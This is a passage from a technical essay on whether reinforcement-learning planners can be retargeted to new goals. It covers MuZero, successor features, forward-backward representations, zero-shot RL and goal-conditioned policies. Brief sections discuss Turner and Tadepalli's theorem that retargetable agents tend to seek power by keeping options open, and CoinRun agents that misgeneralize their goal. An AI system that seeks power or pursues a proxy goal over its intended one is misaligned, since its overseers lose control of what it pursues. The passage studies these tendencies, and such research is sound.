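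Judging by the corridor, this reply works better if one also removes the old values. If we set them all to 0 and keep *D* = 1, the planner steps at random when its options tie. From square 3 it reaches the new goal in six moves on average, while the direct route takes two. With the old values it never reaches it. In a game as large as chess, however, random moves would almost never lead to a distant goal, so the engine would need new values.

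Another participant suggested using the same tools to guide retraining instead of retargeting. If researchers can find a search inside a trained model and read its target, they can restart training with different settings until the target is the one they want. This would take much more compute than an edit, but the heuristics would develop along with the new goal.

### MuZero's task-bound model

A new goal can make a planner's learned model of the world unsuitable, as well as its learned values. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is an example. Classical planning programs are given the rules of their environment, but MuZero learns an abstract model and searches with that, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

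MuZero turns what it observes into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second learned function takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third predicts the value and a policy from any hidden state. The search is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves more often than others and averages the results. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, give the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

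loss = Σ<sub>*k*=0…*K*</sub> (reward error + value error + policy error),

where *k* counts steps into the imagined future.

All three errors in MuZero's loss depend on the training task. The target reward is the one the task gave, and the target value is a sum of such rewards plus an estimate from the search. The target policy is each move's share of the visits made during the search for high rewards. The loss has no term for predicting the next board or screen. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced EfficientZero, also notes that MuZero learns its model solely from predicting reward, value and policy.

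MuZero is therefore not directly trained to represent anything that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose it learns to leave a maze that contains useless keys. Its hidden state may not record which keys the agent has picked up. If it doesn't, and the new goal is to collect the keys, even an unlimited search through the model couldn't find a good plan, because the model doesn't distinguish a route that collects them from one that doesn't.

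He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well such models evaluate behaviour other than their own. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

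He and colleagues also removed the learned policy that normally guides the search and replaced the learned values with simulated play inside the model. This search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much worse than with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. They concluded that the learned policy both speeds up the search and keeps it where the model is accurate. They never changed the goal, but a new goal usually calls for actions that the old policy would rarely take, and the model is worst at predicting the results of those actions.

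### Changing the reward

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, did change the reward. Their task has two places where an episode can end. At first, one pays 4 and the other pays 2, so a trained agent usually heads for the 4. The experimenters then reduce the 4 to 1 and let the agent train only near that place, from which it can't escape. Finally they start it midway between the two and measure how much more training it needs before it reliably heads for the 2. An ideal planner needs none. This is an easier test than retargeting, because the agent's weights may change as it learns the new reward.

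On a small grid, a planner that recomputed all its values at every step needed no further training when the goal changed. Another planner learned the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current square. It scored 1.72 on a measure of training steps, in thousands, weighted by how often the agent failed (lower is better). Models that predicted several steps at once did much worse, scoring 24.87 for two steps and 34.77 for five, compared with 1.68 for a similar one-step model. The outcome of several steps depends on how the agent acts in between, so these models' predictions reflected the old policy.

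Van Seijen and colleagues ran the test on MuZero using a version of Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must build up speed to climb a hill. MuZero's best setting scored 2.24, where lower is better. This was not ideal, but it was clearly better than the 7.30 scored by Sarsa(λ), which learns values without a model and does not search. They suspected that MuZero fell short because it depended on its old policy, but they had not established this.

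Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, attributed MuZero's result partly to its updating values only for situations it visits. In their own grid, planners that had failed to adapt mostly moved back and forth and received no reward, much like the corridor planner with *D* = 1. Sarsa(λ) did better by continuing to go to the old goal, which still gave a reward of 1.

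Stale values can't explain every failure. Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets, and neither adapted when the reward at one target fell. PlaNet plans without a value function, and both systems failed because of their learned reward models. If the system kept its old data, the model continued to overestimate the reward at the changed target. When the experimenters cleared the data, the model lost what it had learned about rewards everywhere else.

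Some evidence also suggests that search helps with new tasks. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) trained MuZero on sets of robot-arm tasks and tested it on others without further training. MuZero did better than Q-learning, which learns the values of actions and does not search. But the paper suggests that models trained like MuZero's may work poorly on new tasks, because they may over-represent features that were important in the training tasks.

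### How much the search adds

How much we can achieve by giving the search a new goal depends on how much of the system's skill comes from search. Hamrick and colleagues measured this for MuZero on eight tasks, including Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, on a scale where random play scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead in training and didn't search in the final test had a median score of 46.7%. Deeper search during training raised this to 68.5% when it was used only to improve the training targets, 66.7% when it was used only to choose moves, and 90.3% when it was used for both. These versions didn't search in the final test either, so by then most of the benefit of search was stored in the network.

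In a separate comparison, searching at test time improved the score by 7.4 percentage points. The gain was small on most tasks but large in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The experimenters also replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search that ignored the learned policy and relied on the learned values. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. In Sokoban, choosing whichever of the five possible actions led to the highest value was substantially worse than following the policy without search. The values were for the right goal but were unreliable for moves that the policy rarely made.

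Hamrick and colleagues also tested agents on new mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game. Search with a perfect simulator helped, especially when agents had trained on only a few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes.

In 2026, Chang and colleagues added the same search procedure to two similar methods, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. It improved TD-MPC2 but made MR.Q worse, although MR.Q's model was about as accurate. MR.Q got worse because search picks actions the value function wasn't trained on, and tends to pick those whose values are overestimated. Training several value functions and using the lowest estimate largely solved the problem, and the resulting method did well across more than 50 tasks. This corrects for errors in estimating value for the original goal, but if the planner is given a new goal, the lowest estimate is still for the old one.

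*When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a simulated robot, using a learned value to choose among eight candidate actions gave a success rate 1.66 percentage points lower than choosing at random. Even choosing with hindsight gained only 1.40 points, and possibly nothing, because all the candidates had the same outcome in 82% of situations. The study tested only one robot model on one set of tasks. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) reports that search was much less successful with values of situations than with values of actions, though the method behind the action values was also stronger to begin with.

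Other systems gain a lot from computation at decision time. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) found in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* that extra training during play often substantially improved on the stored strategy in games with hidden information. In *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tree search raised a language model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from about 30% with one simulation to about 56% with 128. But that system uses a learned value function both to guide the search and to choose the final answer. If the goal changed, both steps would still rely on values learned for the old goal, and more simulations would only find answers with higher learned values.

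## Systems that accept new goals without searching

For each situation, a program can store how much each later situation contributes to the total reward it expects, rather than only the total. It can then compute values for a new goal without searching ahead, and so pass the retargetability test.

### Storing visits instead of values

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which stores how often each situation will follow from each other situation under one policy. To derive it, suppose a walker follows a policy *π* from square *s* and arrives at squares *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on. The total discounted reward is

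*V*<sup>*π*</sup>(*s*) = *r*(*s*₁) + *γr*(*s*₂) + *γ*²*r*(*s*₃) + …,

where *r*(*s*′) is the reward for arriving at *s*′. The terms are in order of time, but we can group them by square instead. Each square then contributes its reward multiplied by the sum of the discounts that apply when the walker arrives there:

*V*<sup>*π*</sup>(*s*) = Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *M*<sup>*π*</sup>(*s*, *s*′) *r*(*s*′).

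The successor representation, *M*<sup>*π*</sup>(*s*, *s*′), is the expected number of arrivals at *s*′, with later arrivals counting for less. (The usual definition also counts the starting square, but here only arrivals earn a reward.) *M* contains no rewards, so a program that has stored it can easily recompute the correct values for policy *π* after any change to the rewards, as *Reward Bases* notes.

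In the five-square corridor, a walker who always goes right from square 3 arrives at square 4 immediately and at square 5 one step later. The stored arrivals are therefore 1 for square 4 and 0.9 for square 5. With the goal at square 5, the value of square 3 is 0.9, as before. If entering square 4 now costs 0.5, the value becomes −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4.

### Adding a second policy

If the goal moves to square 1, arrivals stored under "always go right" are almost useless, because a walker who always goes right never gets there. *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* describes the general problem that stored predictions depend on the policy, and a new goal usually calls for a different policy.

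Suppose the program also stores arrivals under "always go left". To choose a move, it needs the arrivals that follow each possible first step. From square 3, it has four rows of numbers:

| First step, then policy | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then always left | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, then always right | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
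| Right, then always left | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, then always right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

With a reward of 1 at square 1, the rows score 0.9, 0, 0.729 and 0. The best score for going left is 0.9 and the best for going right is 0.729, so the program goes left. Without the "always left" rows, both moves would score 0 and the program would have to guess. The same two policies are enough for a goal on any of the five squares.

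*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) calls this method generalized policy improvement. It proves that if the stored values are exact, choosing the action with the highest value under any stored policy does at least as well as each of those policies. If the values are off by up to *ε*, the method can do worse than the best stored policy by at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*).

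The result can be better than any stored policy. Suppose the walker earns 1 for every arrival at square 3. If it always goes left or always goes right from there, it never returns and earns nothing. But the table gives 0.9 for stepping left and then going right, and 0.9 for the reverse. The program steps off the square, and stepping back then scores highest, so it keeps returning. It was never given a policy for patrolling a square, which is a different kind of goal from reaching one.

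Comparing four rows does not amount to a search, because the program does not work out any of the routes it compares. Each row already includes everything that follows the first step. If choosing the highest of a few stored scores counted as search, any agent that looks up the value of each action and takes the best one would also be searching. Barreto and colleagues do say, however, that their method corresponds "in some sense" to planning at a higher level of abstraction.

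### Successor features

A table with an entry for every pair of squares is impractical in large environments. Barreto and colleagues therefore describe each step by a short list of features, *φ*, such as whether the agent has picked up a certain type of object. They write the reward as *φ*·*w*, where *w* lists how much each feature is worth. The dot means that we multiply matching entries and add the results. The same regrouping as before gives

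*Q*<sup>*π*</sup>(*s*, *a*) = *ψ*<sup>*π*</sup>(*s*, *a*)·*w*.

Here *Q*<sup>*π*</sup>(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following *π*, and *ψ*<sup>*π*</sup> is the expected discounted total of each feature. These totals, called successor features, satisfy a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, so an agent can learn them with the usual methods for learning values. When the goal changes, only *w* has to change.

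Barreto and colleagues also give an upper bound on how much the agent can lose on a new goal. If the agent's stored values are exact, the loss is at most 2/(1 − *γ*) times the largest size of *φ* times the distance from the new *w* to the nearest *w* for which the agent has stored an optimal policy. In the corridor, the *w*s for goals at squares 1 and 5 are √2 apart. If the agent has a policy only for square 5 and the new goal is square 1, the bound is 20 × √2, or about 28. No value in the corridor exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

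The test used a simulated four-room space with three types of object, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 tasks, the method earned more than twice as much reward as one that reused old policies differently. However, the agent kept learning during each task, so the result does not show how much of that reward came from retargeting alone.

A second experiment, with a simulated robot arm, was closer to a retargeting test. The agent trained on 4 target positions and improved on 8 others without training on them. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had built the test goals into its representation. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), showed that some guarantees also hold for rewards that the features can't express exactly.

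### Universal value functions

Another approach is to make the goal an input to the value function. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained networks to estimate *V*(*s*, *g*), the value of situation *s* for goal *g*. In the corridor, a formula is enough:

*V*(*s*, *g*) = 0.9<sup>|*s* − *g*| − 1</sup>, for *s* ≠ *g*.

For a goal at square 1, the formula correctly gives 1 at square 2 and 0.9 at square 3. A program using this formula can pursue any goal in the corridor without storing a route or a policy. It steps to the neighbour with the higher value, or to the goal itself when the goal is adjacent.

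For less regular environments, Schaul and colleagues used two networks. One turns the situation into a list of numbers, the other turns the goal into a list of the same length, and the value is the dot product of the two lists. To train the networks, they first made a table of known values with a row for each situation and a column for each goal. They then found short lists whose dot products approximately reproduced the table and trained the networks to output those lists. For a new goal, the system computes one new list without changing any weights.

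On a small grid with deadly lava squares, networks trained with a random half of the squares as goals produced values good enough to guide an agent to goals in the other half. In a maze with four rooms, a system trained on goals in three of the rooms could also reach goals in the fourth. It had already learned about being in the fourth room's squares, and because its two networks shared features, some of that learning also applied to reaching them.

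These goals were all squares to reach, so the tests show success only on new goals of that kind. A value function could in principle take a description of any reward as its goal, but it would have to learn how to use that description.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed a system that accepts any reward after training. It learns two functions, *F* and *B*, and a family of policies labelled by a list of numbers, *z*. The policy for *z* is

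*π*<sub>*z*</sub>(*s*) = the action *a* that maximizes *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*z*.

Training makes *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*B*(*s*′, *a*′) approximate how often the agent will take action *a*′ in situation *s*′ if it starts with action *a* in *s* and then follows *π*<sub>*z*</sub>. As in the successor representation, later visits count for less. The system also divides this weighted count by how common the pair (*s*′, *a*′) is in the training data.

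When a new reward arrives, the system computes

*z*<sub>*R*</sub> = average of *r*(*s*, *a*) *B*(*s*, *a*) over the training data

and follows the policy labelled *z*<sub>*R*</sub>. This works for the following reason. The value of a policy is the sum of its expected visits multiplied by their rewards. If we replace the visits with *F*·*B*, the value of *π*<sub>*z*</sub> for the new reward becomes *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*z*<sub>*R*</sub>. If *z* equals *z*<sub>*R*</sub>, this is exactly the quantity that the policy maximizes, so the policy always takes the best action according to its own values. Its values then satisfy the Bellman equation for the new reward, which makes the policy optimal. The argument assumes that *F* and *B* are exact.

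The system does not search when the goal changes. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the training as only "pseudo reward-free", because the system practises with many values of *z*, each standing for a task. It also notes that simpler versions may need a compute-heavy search through the stored policies to find the best one for a new reward. Touati and Ollivier avoid this search by using the same label for the reward and its policy.

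Some new goals are easy to write down. To reach *g*₀, we set *z* to *B*(*g*₀). To reach the nearer of two targets, we use *B*(*g*₀) + *B*(*g*₁). To reach *g*₀ while avoiding *g*₁, we use *B*(*g*₀) − *λB*(*g*₁), where *λ* determines the penalty. These labels specify only what is good or bad, not the route. Touati and Ollivier showed successful examples of such goals in two mazes, with a robot arm and in the game Ms. Pac-Man, but they measured success rates only for reaching single targets. On those, the best version did about as well as systems trained specifically to reach targets.

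The length of *z* limits which goals the system can represent. Touati and Ollivier note that the system treats a reward uncorrelated with *B* as if it were zero. In one maze, an agent with a 25-number *z* often stopped right next to its goal, because such a short *z* blurred the reward's location. In Ms. Pac-Man, they trained *B* only on the character's position, so the system could take any goal about position but not, for example, a goal about which pellets remain.

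### Zero-shot reinforcement learning since 2021

Research on such systems is now known as zero-shot reinforcement learning, and the trained systems are often called behavioral foundation models. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines such a model as an agent that, after training without rewards in a fixed environment, can produce approximately optimal policies for a broad family of rewards "without any extra learning or planning".

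These systems can perform well on new goals. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment on simulated robots in which forward-backward representations, on unseen tasks, performed about 80% as well as leading methods trained on each task. A retargeted search with poor heuristics could easily do worse.

The claim that one representation can handle every reward is less secure. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of situations and actions. That is 10 for the corridor and 400 for the ten-by-ten maze with four moves per square. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. But inaccurate values can still lead to the right moves. Schaul and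 colleagues found that short lists were enough for optimal behaviour in their four-room maze, although longer lists made the values more accurate.

Zheng and colleagues also found that training did not converge to an exact solution in an environment with only three situations. They attribute this to a circular dependency, since *F* and *B* must predict visits under policies that *F* itself defines. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns only the visits of the policy that collected the data, then chooses the best first action for the new reward. They report an average improvement of 24%, but it varied by task. The score rose from 246 to 645 on a four-legged robot, but only from 2 to 3 on a cube-moving task, where a method that learns distances to goals scored 30.

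The corridor shows when this one-step method can work. If the data come from a walker who moves at random, the stored visits include every square. In any maze without loops, all routes to a given exit leave the current square through the same neighbour, so a random walker tends to reach the exit sooner from that neighbour than from any other. One table of 100 × 100 visit counts is therefore enough to find the shortest route to any exit in the ten-by-ten maze.

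The program can fail when there are several rewards. Suppose arriving at square 1 of the corridor gives a reward of 0.6, arriving at square 5 gives 1, and either ends the walk. From square 2, going left is worth 0.6 and going right all the way is worth 0.81. But a random walker often turns back after stepping right, so the value calculated from the stored visits for that step is only about 0.54, and the program goes left. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may be poor if the new goal needs more than one step of improvement.

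Working out *z* from a reward can also introduce errors. Many systems choose *z* by least squares, which makes the predicted rewards as close as possible to the true ones across a set of situations. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the closest match may not give the best policy. Most methods also assume that someone can supply the rewards for a set of situations. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025), Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues instead let the system infer an unseen reward by acting, which took a handful of episodes. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the system uses its stored policies to explore until it finds the reward.

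### A definition without search

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli gave a formal definition of retargetability in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. It applies to any rule that chooses among outcomes using a parameter *θ*, such as a list of how much each outcome is worth. Let *f*(*A* | *θ*) be the probability that the rule chooses an outcome from a set *A*. In the simplest version, the rule is retargetable from *A* to *B* if there is a permutation *σ* (a fixed way of rearranging the parameter) such that, for every *θ*,

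if *f*(*A* | *θ*) > *f*(*B* | *θ*), then *f*(*B* | *σθ*) > *f*(*A* | *σθ*).

In other words, the same rearrangement redirects every choice of *A* over *B*.

Their example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. *A* contains only death, and *B* contains the two fruits. Suppose the agent picks the outcome with the highest number, and that outcome is death. Swapping death's number with the cherry's makes the agent choose the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes the agent choose the apple, so two permutations redirect the agent.

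The main theorem is that if *n* permutations redirect the rule in this way, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many rearrangements of any *θ* favour *B* as favour *A*. The proof is by counting, since each setting that favours *A* has *n* partners that favour *B*, and no two settings share a partner. In the Pac-Man example, two of the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0 make the agent choose death, and the other four make it choose a fruit. Turner and Tadepalli use the theorem to argue that retargetable rules tend to keep more options open, which in Pac-Man means staying alive.

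The definition does not require search. The corridor program with two stored policies satisfies it, because reversing the list of rewards makes the program on square 3 go right wherever it would have gone left. So does a rule that chooses death if *θ* is 1 and a fruit if *θ* is any number from 2 to 6. Even a rule that ignores *θ* and picks one of the three outcomes at random satisfies it, because it never favours death, so there is no choice to redirect. Likewise, a rule that always chooses the cherry is retargetable from *A* to *B*, although nobody can change what it chooses. The definition is therefore far weaker than a requirement that a planner pursue each new goal competently.

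The definition also applies to a different stage, because Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability in learned agents as a property of the training process. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the first room contains a key, and the agent must leave the room to find a sword. If a training method can explore far enough, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword can make the method produce an agent that leaves the room. But the swap happens before training, so the finished agent could be a lookup table of moves that always leads to the sword.

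### Can a harder test rule out stored plans?

A harder test would require a system to accept new kinds of goal. This is a reasonable way to test how retargetable a system is, but it doesn't separate search from stored plans. A value function that accepts only squares to reach would fail. A forward-backward system that can also avoid a square would pass, and so would the corridor program, which can patrol a square it was never trained to patrol. The corridor program can't collect a key on square 1 and then leave at square 5, because the reward at square 5 depends on where the walker has been. It could if it stored visits for ten situations, five with the key and five without. The path-finder can't accept this goal in its original form either, even though it searches.

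We could also change the obstacles. If we put a wall between squares 2 and 3 of the corridor, the stored visits still give a value of 0.9 for going left from square 3, even though square 1 is now unreachable. The path-finder would find no route if given the new map.

Psychologists use a similar distinction. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which people learned two sequences of images that led to different rewards. The experimenters then swapped either the rewards or the final images. A successor representation can adapt to changed rewards without planning with a model of the environment, although researchers have traditionally treated adapting to either change as a sign of such planning. It adapts poorly when one situation no longer leads to another, and *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that people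 have shown the same difficulty.

Changing the obstacles is therefore a better test for search than changing the goal alone. It isn't conclusive, since a searching system would fail if its model of the walls were fixed in its weights. It also tests whether a system can use new information about its environment, not whether its goal can be replaced. A system can have either ability without the other. The corridor program accepts a goal on any square but fails when a wall appears. A search that always heads for the top-right corner may adapt to any wall and still have no way to accept another exit.

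We could also limit storage. *Model-based spatial navigation in the hippocampus-ventral striatum circuit* notes that storing many goals takes less space when knowledge of how the environment works is kept separate from knowledge of what is valuable. In the ten-by-ten maze, the path-finder needs about 2,580 bits, while the random walker's table needs 320,000 if each of its 10,000 numbers takes 32 bits. A limit of 3,000 bits would exclude the table but not the corridor formula, which is short because the corridor is regular. Touati and Ollivier argue that lists of four numbers are enough for navigation on an open two-dimensional grid. A trained network may also have millions of weights, which is plenty of room to store answers for a small maze.

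Some rules that don't search would still meet all three conditions. In any maze without loops, a walker who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually reach every square. This rule needs almost no storage, works when the walls change, and can be used to reach a new exit or to find a key before leaving. To exclude it, we must also require short routes. A small system that finds short routes to new kinds of goal in unfamiliar mazes probably works them out when it needs them. But a system could fail this test because of its map, its memory or the length of its routes, even if its goal is easy to replace.

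## Tests that change the goal given in the input

The simplest test of a trained network's retargetability is to change only the goal in the input and see where the agent goes. This can show whether the agent pursues the new goal, but not how it finds a route there.

### Designing the test

Suppose a network takes a maze and an exit as input. We train it on some of the 100 possible exits and test it on the others, in the same mazes and from the same starting squares. If the walls changed too, we couldn't tell whether a failure came from the new goal or the new maze.

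How we interpret a success depends on which exits we hold out of training. If we choose them at random, most will be next to training exits, so the agent could head for a training exit and reach a held-out one almost by accident. Holding out every exit in one corner of the maze is a harder test, similar to the one Schaul and colleagues ran when they kept the goals in a fourth room out of training.

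A test of new combinations uses only familiar parts. For example, the agent might have to cross from the left side to the right after practising only the routes from the left side to the middle and from the middle to the right side. In a test of new kinds of goal, it might have to avoid a square, if the input can express such a goal.

New goals should also be about as difficult as old ones, or a lower score may only mean that the new exits are further away. Comparing the retargeted agent with one that ignores the goal shows how often success would come from luck. A second useful comparison is with an agent trained on the new goal from the start, using the same network and data. If that agent reaches the new exit in 60% of trials and the retargeted one in 55%, retargeting has lowered the success rate by only 5 percentage points, even if both reach the old exits 95% of the time.

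### Learning from missed goals

A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as part of its input. Like the universal value functions in the previous section, it needs practice with many goals. An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal learns nothing from failed attempts, and at first nearly all its attempts fail. The usual remedy is hindsight relabelling, which was popularized by a 2017 method called Hindsight Experience Replay.

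Suppose an agent on square 1 of the corridor has square 5 as its goal, but walks to 2, 3 and back to 2 before time runs out. It earns nothing, although it has shown how to reach squares 2 and 3. Relabelling uses this in four steps:

1. Store each move together with the goal the agent had.
2. Replace that goal with a square the agent reached later in the same walk.
3. Recompute the reward for the new goal.
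4. Train on the altered record.

If the goal in the record is changed to square 3, the step from 2 to 3 earns a reward of 1. The altered record is still accurate because the goal does not affect how the environment responds to a move, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out. The goal does affect which moves the agent chooses, so the training method must be able to learn from moves that the agent would not have chosen for the new goal.

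*GCHR* (2025) writes the goals available for relabelling a move at time *t* as

{*φ*(*s*<sub>*t*′</sub>) : *t* ≤ *t*′ ≤ *T*},

where *T* is the end of the walk and *φ* gives the goal that a situation achieves. As *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) explains, the lessons become harder by themselves. Early walks are nearly random and supply easy goals, while later ones end closer to the goals the agent was meant to reach. But the agent must still get somewhere near those goals by exploring. If they are far from the start, *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes, the chance of this falls exponentially with distance, and the agent goes on learning only from its failures.

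Hindsight Experience Replay also assumes that rewards are all-or-nothing and that each situation achieves exactly one goal. The goal "reach this square" fits both assumptions, but "collect the key and then leave" does not fit the second if a situation records only the agent's position, as in the corridor. Standard relabelling therefore usually gives an agent practice with many goals of a single kind.

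Relabelling also makes it harder to hold goals out of training, because an agent that has walked across a square may have trained on it as a goal even if nobody requested it. A sound test has to exclude the held-out squares from relabelling too.

### How well goal-conditioned policies generalize

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a large set of tests for policies that learn to reach goals from fixed recordings, without rewards or practice of their own. It compares six methods, each of which learns a policy that turns a situation and a goal into an action. On each task, it measures how often the policy reaches five preset goals.

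Some of the tasks isolate new combinations. A simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze, and the policy learns from one of two sets of recordings. One shows long walks between random places. The other shows only short walks of up to four cells, so the policy must join as many as eight of them. A method called HIQL, which first chooses a waypoint and then an action, had these success rates:

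| Maze | Long recordings | Short recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 96% | 94% |
| Large | 91% | 67% |
| Giant | 65% | 2% |

Both columns use the same mazes and robot, so the difficulty of walking can't explain the difference. The policy can join a few familiar pieces into a new route, but it can't join many.

Another method, QRL, learns distances that obey the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The network therefore has a built-in rule for joining routes. After training on short recordings, QRL succeeded in 50% of trials in the giant maze when it controlled a simple moving point, but in none when it controlled the four-legged robot. The other five methods scored 0 even with the moving point.

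Park and colleagues also trained policies for a robot arm on recordings of a script that moved one random block at a time. The policies had to produce specified arrangements of one, two, three or four blocks, and the best success rates were 68%, 40%, 4% and 0%. These figures are harder to interpret, because arranging four blocks is more difficult than arranging one, whether or not the goal is new. OGBench offers a way to separate the difficulty of the task from the difficulty of retargeting. It has a single-goal version of each goal, in which an ordinary agent trains on the same recordings with rewards for that goal alone. If an agent trained only for one four-block arrangement also fails, the problem is not specific to retargeting. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses these versions to compare single-goal agents.

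*Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) compares two agents on three small problems. One agent chose its own goals and learned by relabelling, without seeing the task's reward. The other used the same learning algorithm but trained on the reward. On a grid with a cliff, the goal-choosing agent found the best route slightly sooner. On a slippery frozen lake, it took two to three times as long to reach a similar score. In a version of Mountain Car with one hill harder to climb than the other, it reached the harder summit only intermittently, while the reward-trained agent reached it in two of eight runs.

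The agent's average success over all goals was fairly steady, but its success on individual goals rose and fell sharply during training. This also happened in Mountain Car, which is deterministic, so randomness in the environment can't fully explain it. An average can therefore hide that an agent has lost the ability to reach a particular goal. In Mountain Car, the goal input also had to specify both a position and a speed, although the actual task was to reach the summit at any speed.

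### An explicit search with a distant goal

By Wentworth's argument, the easiest planner to retarget should be one with an explicit search and a separate goal. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, tested planners of this type. Each uses a frozen world model, a network that predicts the results of actions and whose weights no longer change. The goal is an image. The model turns the current image into a list of numbers, *z*, and the search looks for the block of five actions, *u*, that minimizes

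‖*F*(*z*, *u*) − *q*‖²,

where *F* predicts the list of numbers after the block and *q* is the target, normally the encoded goal image. To change the goal, one only has to replace *q*.

In each round, the search scores 300 blocks and uses the best 30 to decide which blocks to try next. The team tested it on four simulated tasks, with goals that had taken 100 to 150 actions to reach in a recording. With 30 rounds per decision, the search reached the goal in 9.2% of trials on average. When the team replaced the final goal with a series of nearer targets, the same model and search succeeded in 59.8% of trials. On every task, two rounds aimed at a nearer target did better than 30 rounds aimed at the final goal.

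A small example from their proof shows how a search can fail although it has the right goal and makes perfect predictions. An agent moves along the curve (*s*, *s*²) towards a goal at (2, 4), and each action increases *s* by at most 1/8. Its squared distance from the goal is

*D*(*s*) = (*s* − 2)² + (*s*² − 4)².

At *s* = −1, *D* is 18. Five full steps take the agent to *s* = −0.375, where *D* is about 20.5, because the curve first dips away from the goal. Standing still gets the best score, so the agent never moves. It would need to look eleven actions ahead to find a lower *D*. The distance to the goal is a heuristic here, and it misleads the agent as straight-line distance does in a maze with dead ends. Unlike the stale values in the corridor, however, it is computed from the new goal.

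The simulated robots behaved similarly. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, 125 attempts failed when the target was the final goal, and 100 of those ended with the block hardly moving. With nearer targets, the system temporarily moved further from the goal in all 89 successful attempts.

Liu and colleagues took the nearer targets from the model's training recordings, not from the search. They found a recorded stretch that began like the current image and ended like the goal, and used the image five actions into it as the target. They also gave the planner the number of actions between start and goal in the original recording. Much of the route therefore came from these recordings. In a version that could use recorded actions, replaying them succeeded in 83.0% of trials, and using the model to choose among eight recorded blocks raised this only to 83.8%. The model helped more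 when the robot started slightly out of position, where choosing with the model succeeded in 72.3% of trials and replay in 65.6%.

### Competent agents that ignore the new goal

So far the goal has had its own place in the input, but often an agent must recognize its goal in a picture of the scene. It may learn to rely on something else in the picture. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

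They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent running to the end sometimes hits the coin by accident, so they worked out how often it would have missed an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, suggests caution about such differences. It found an advantage of 3.63% for a standard agent, but this could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava and getting stuck less.

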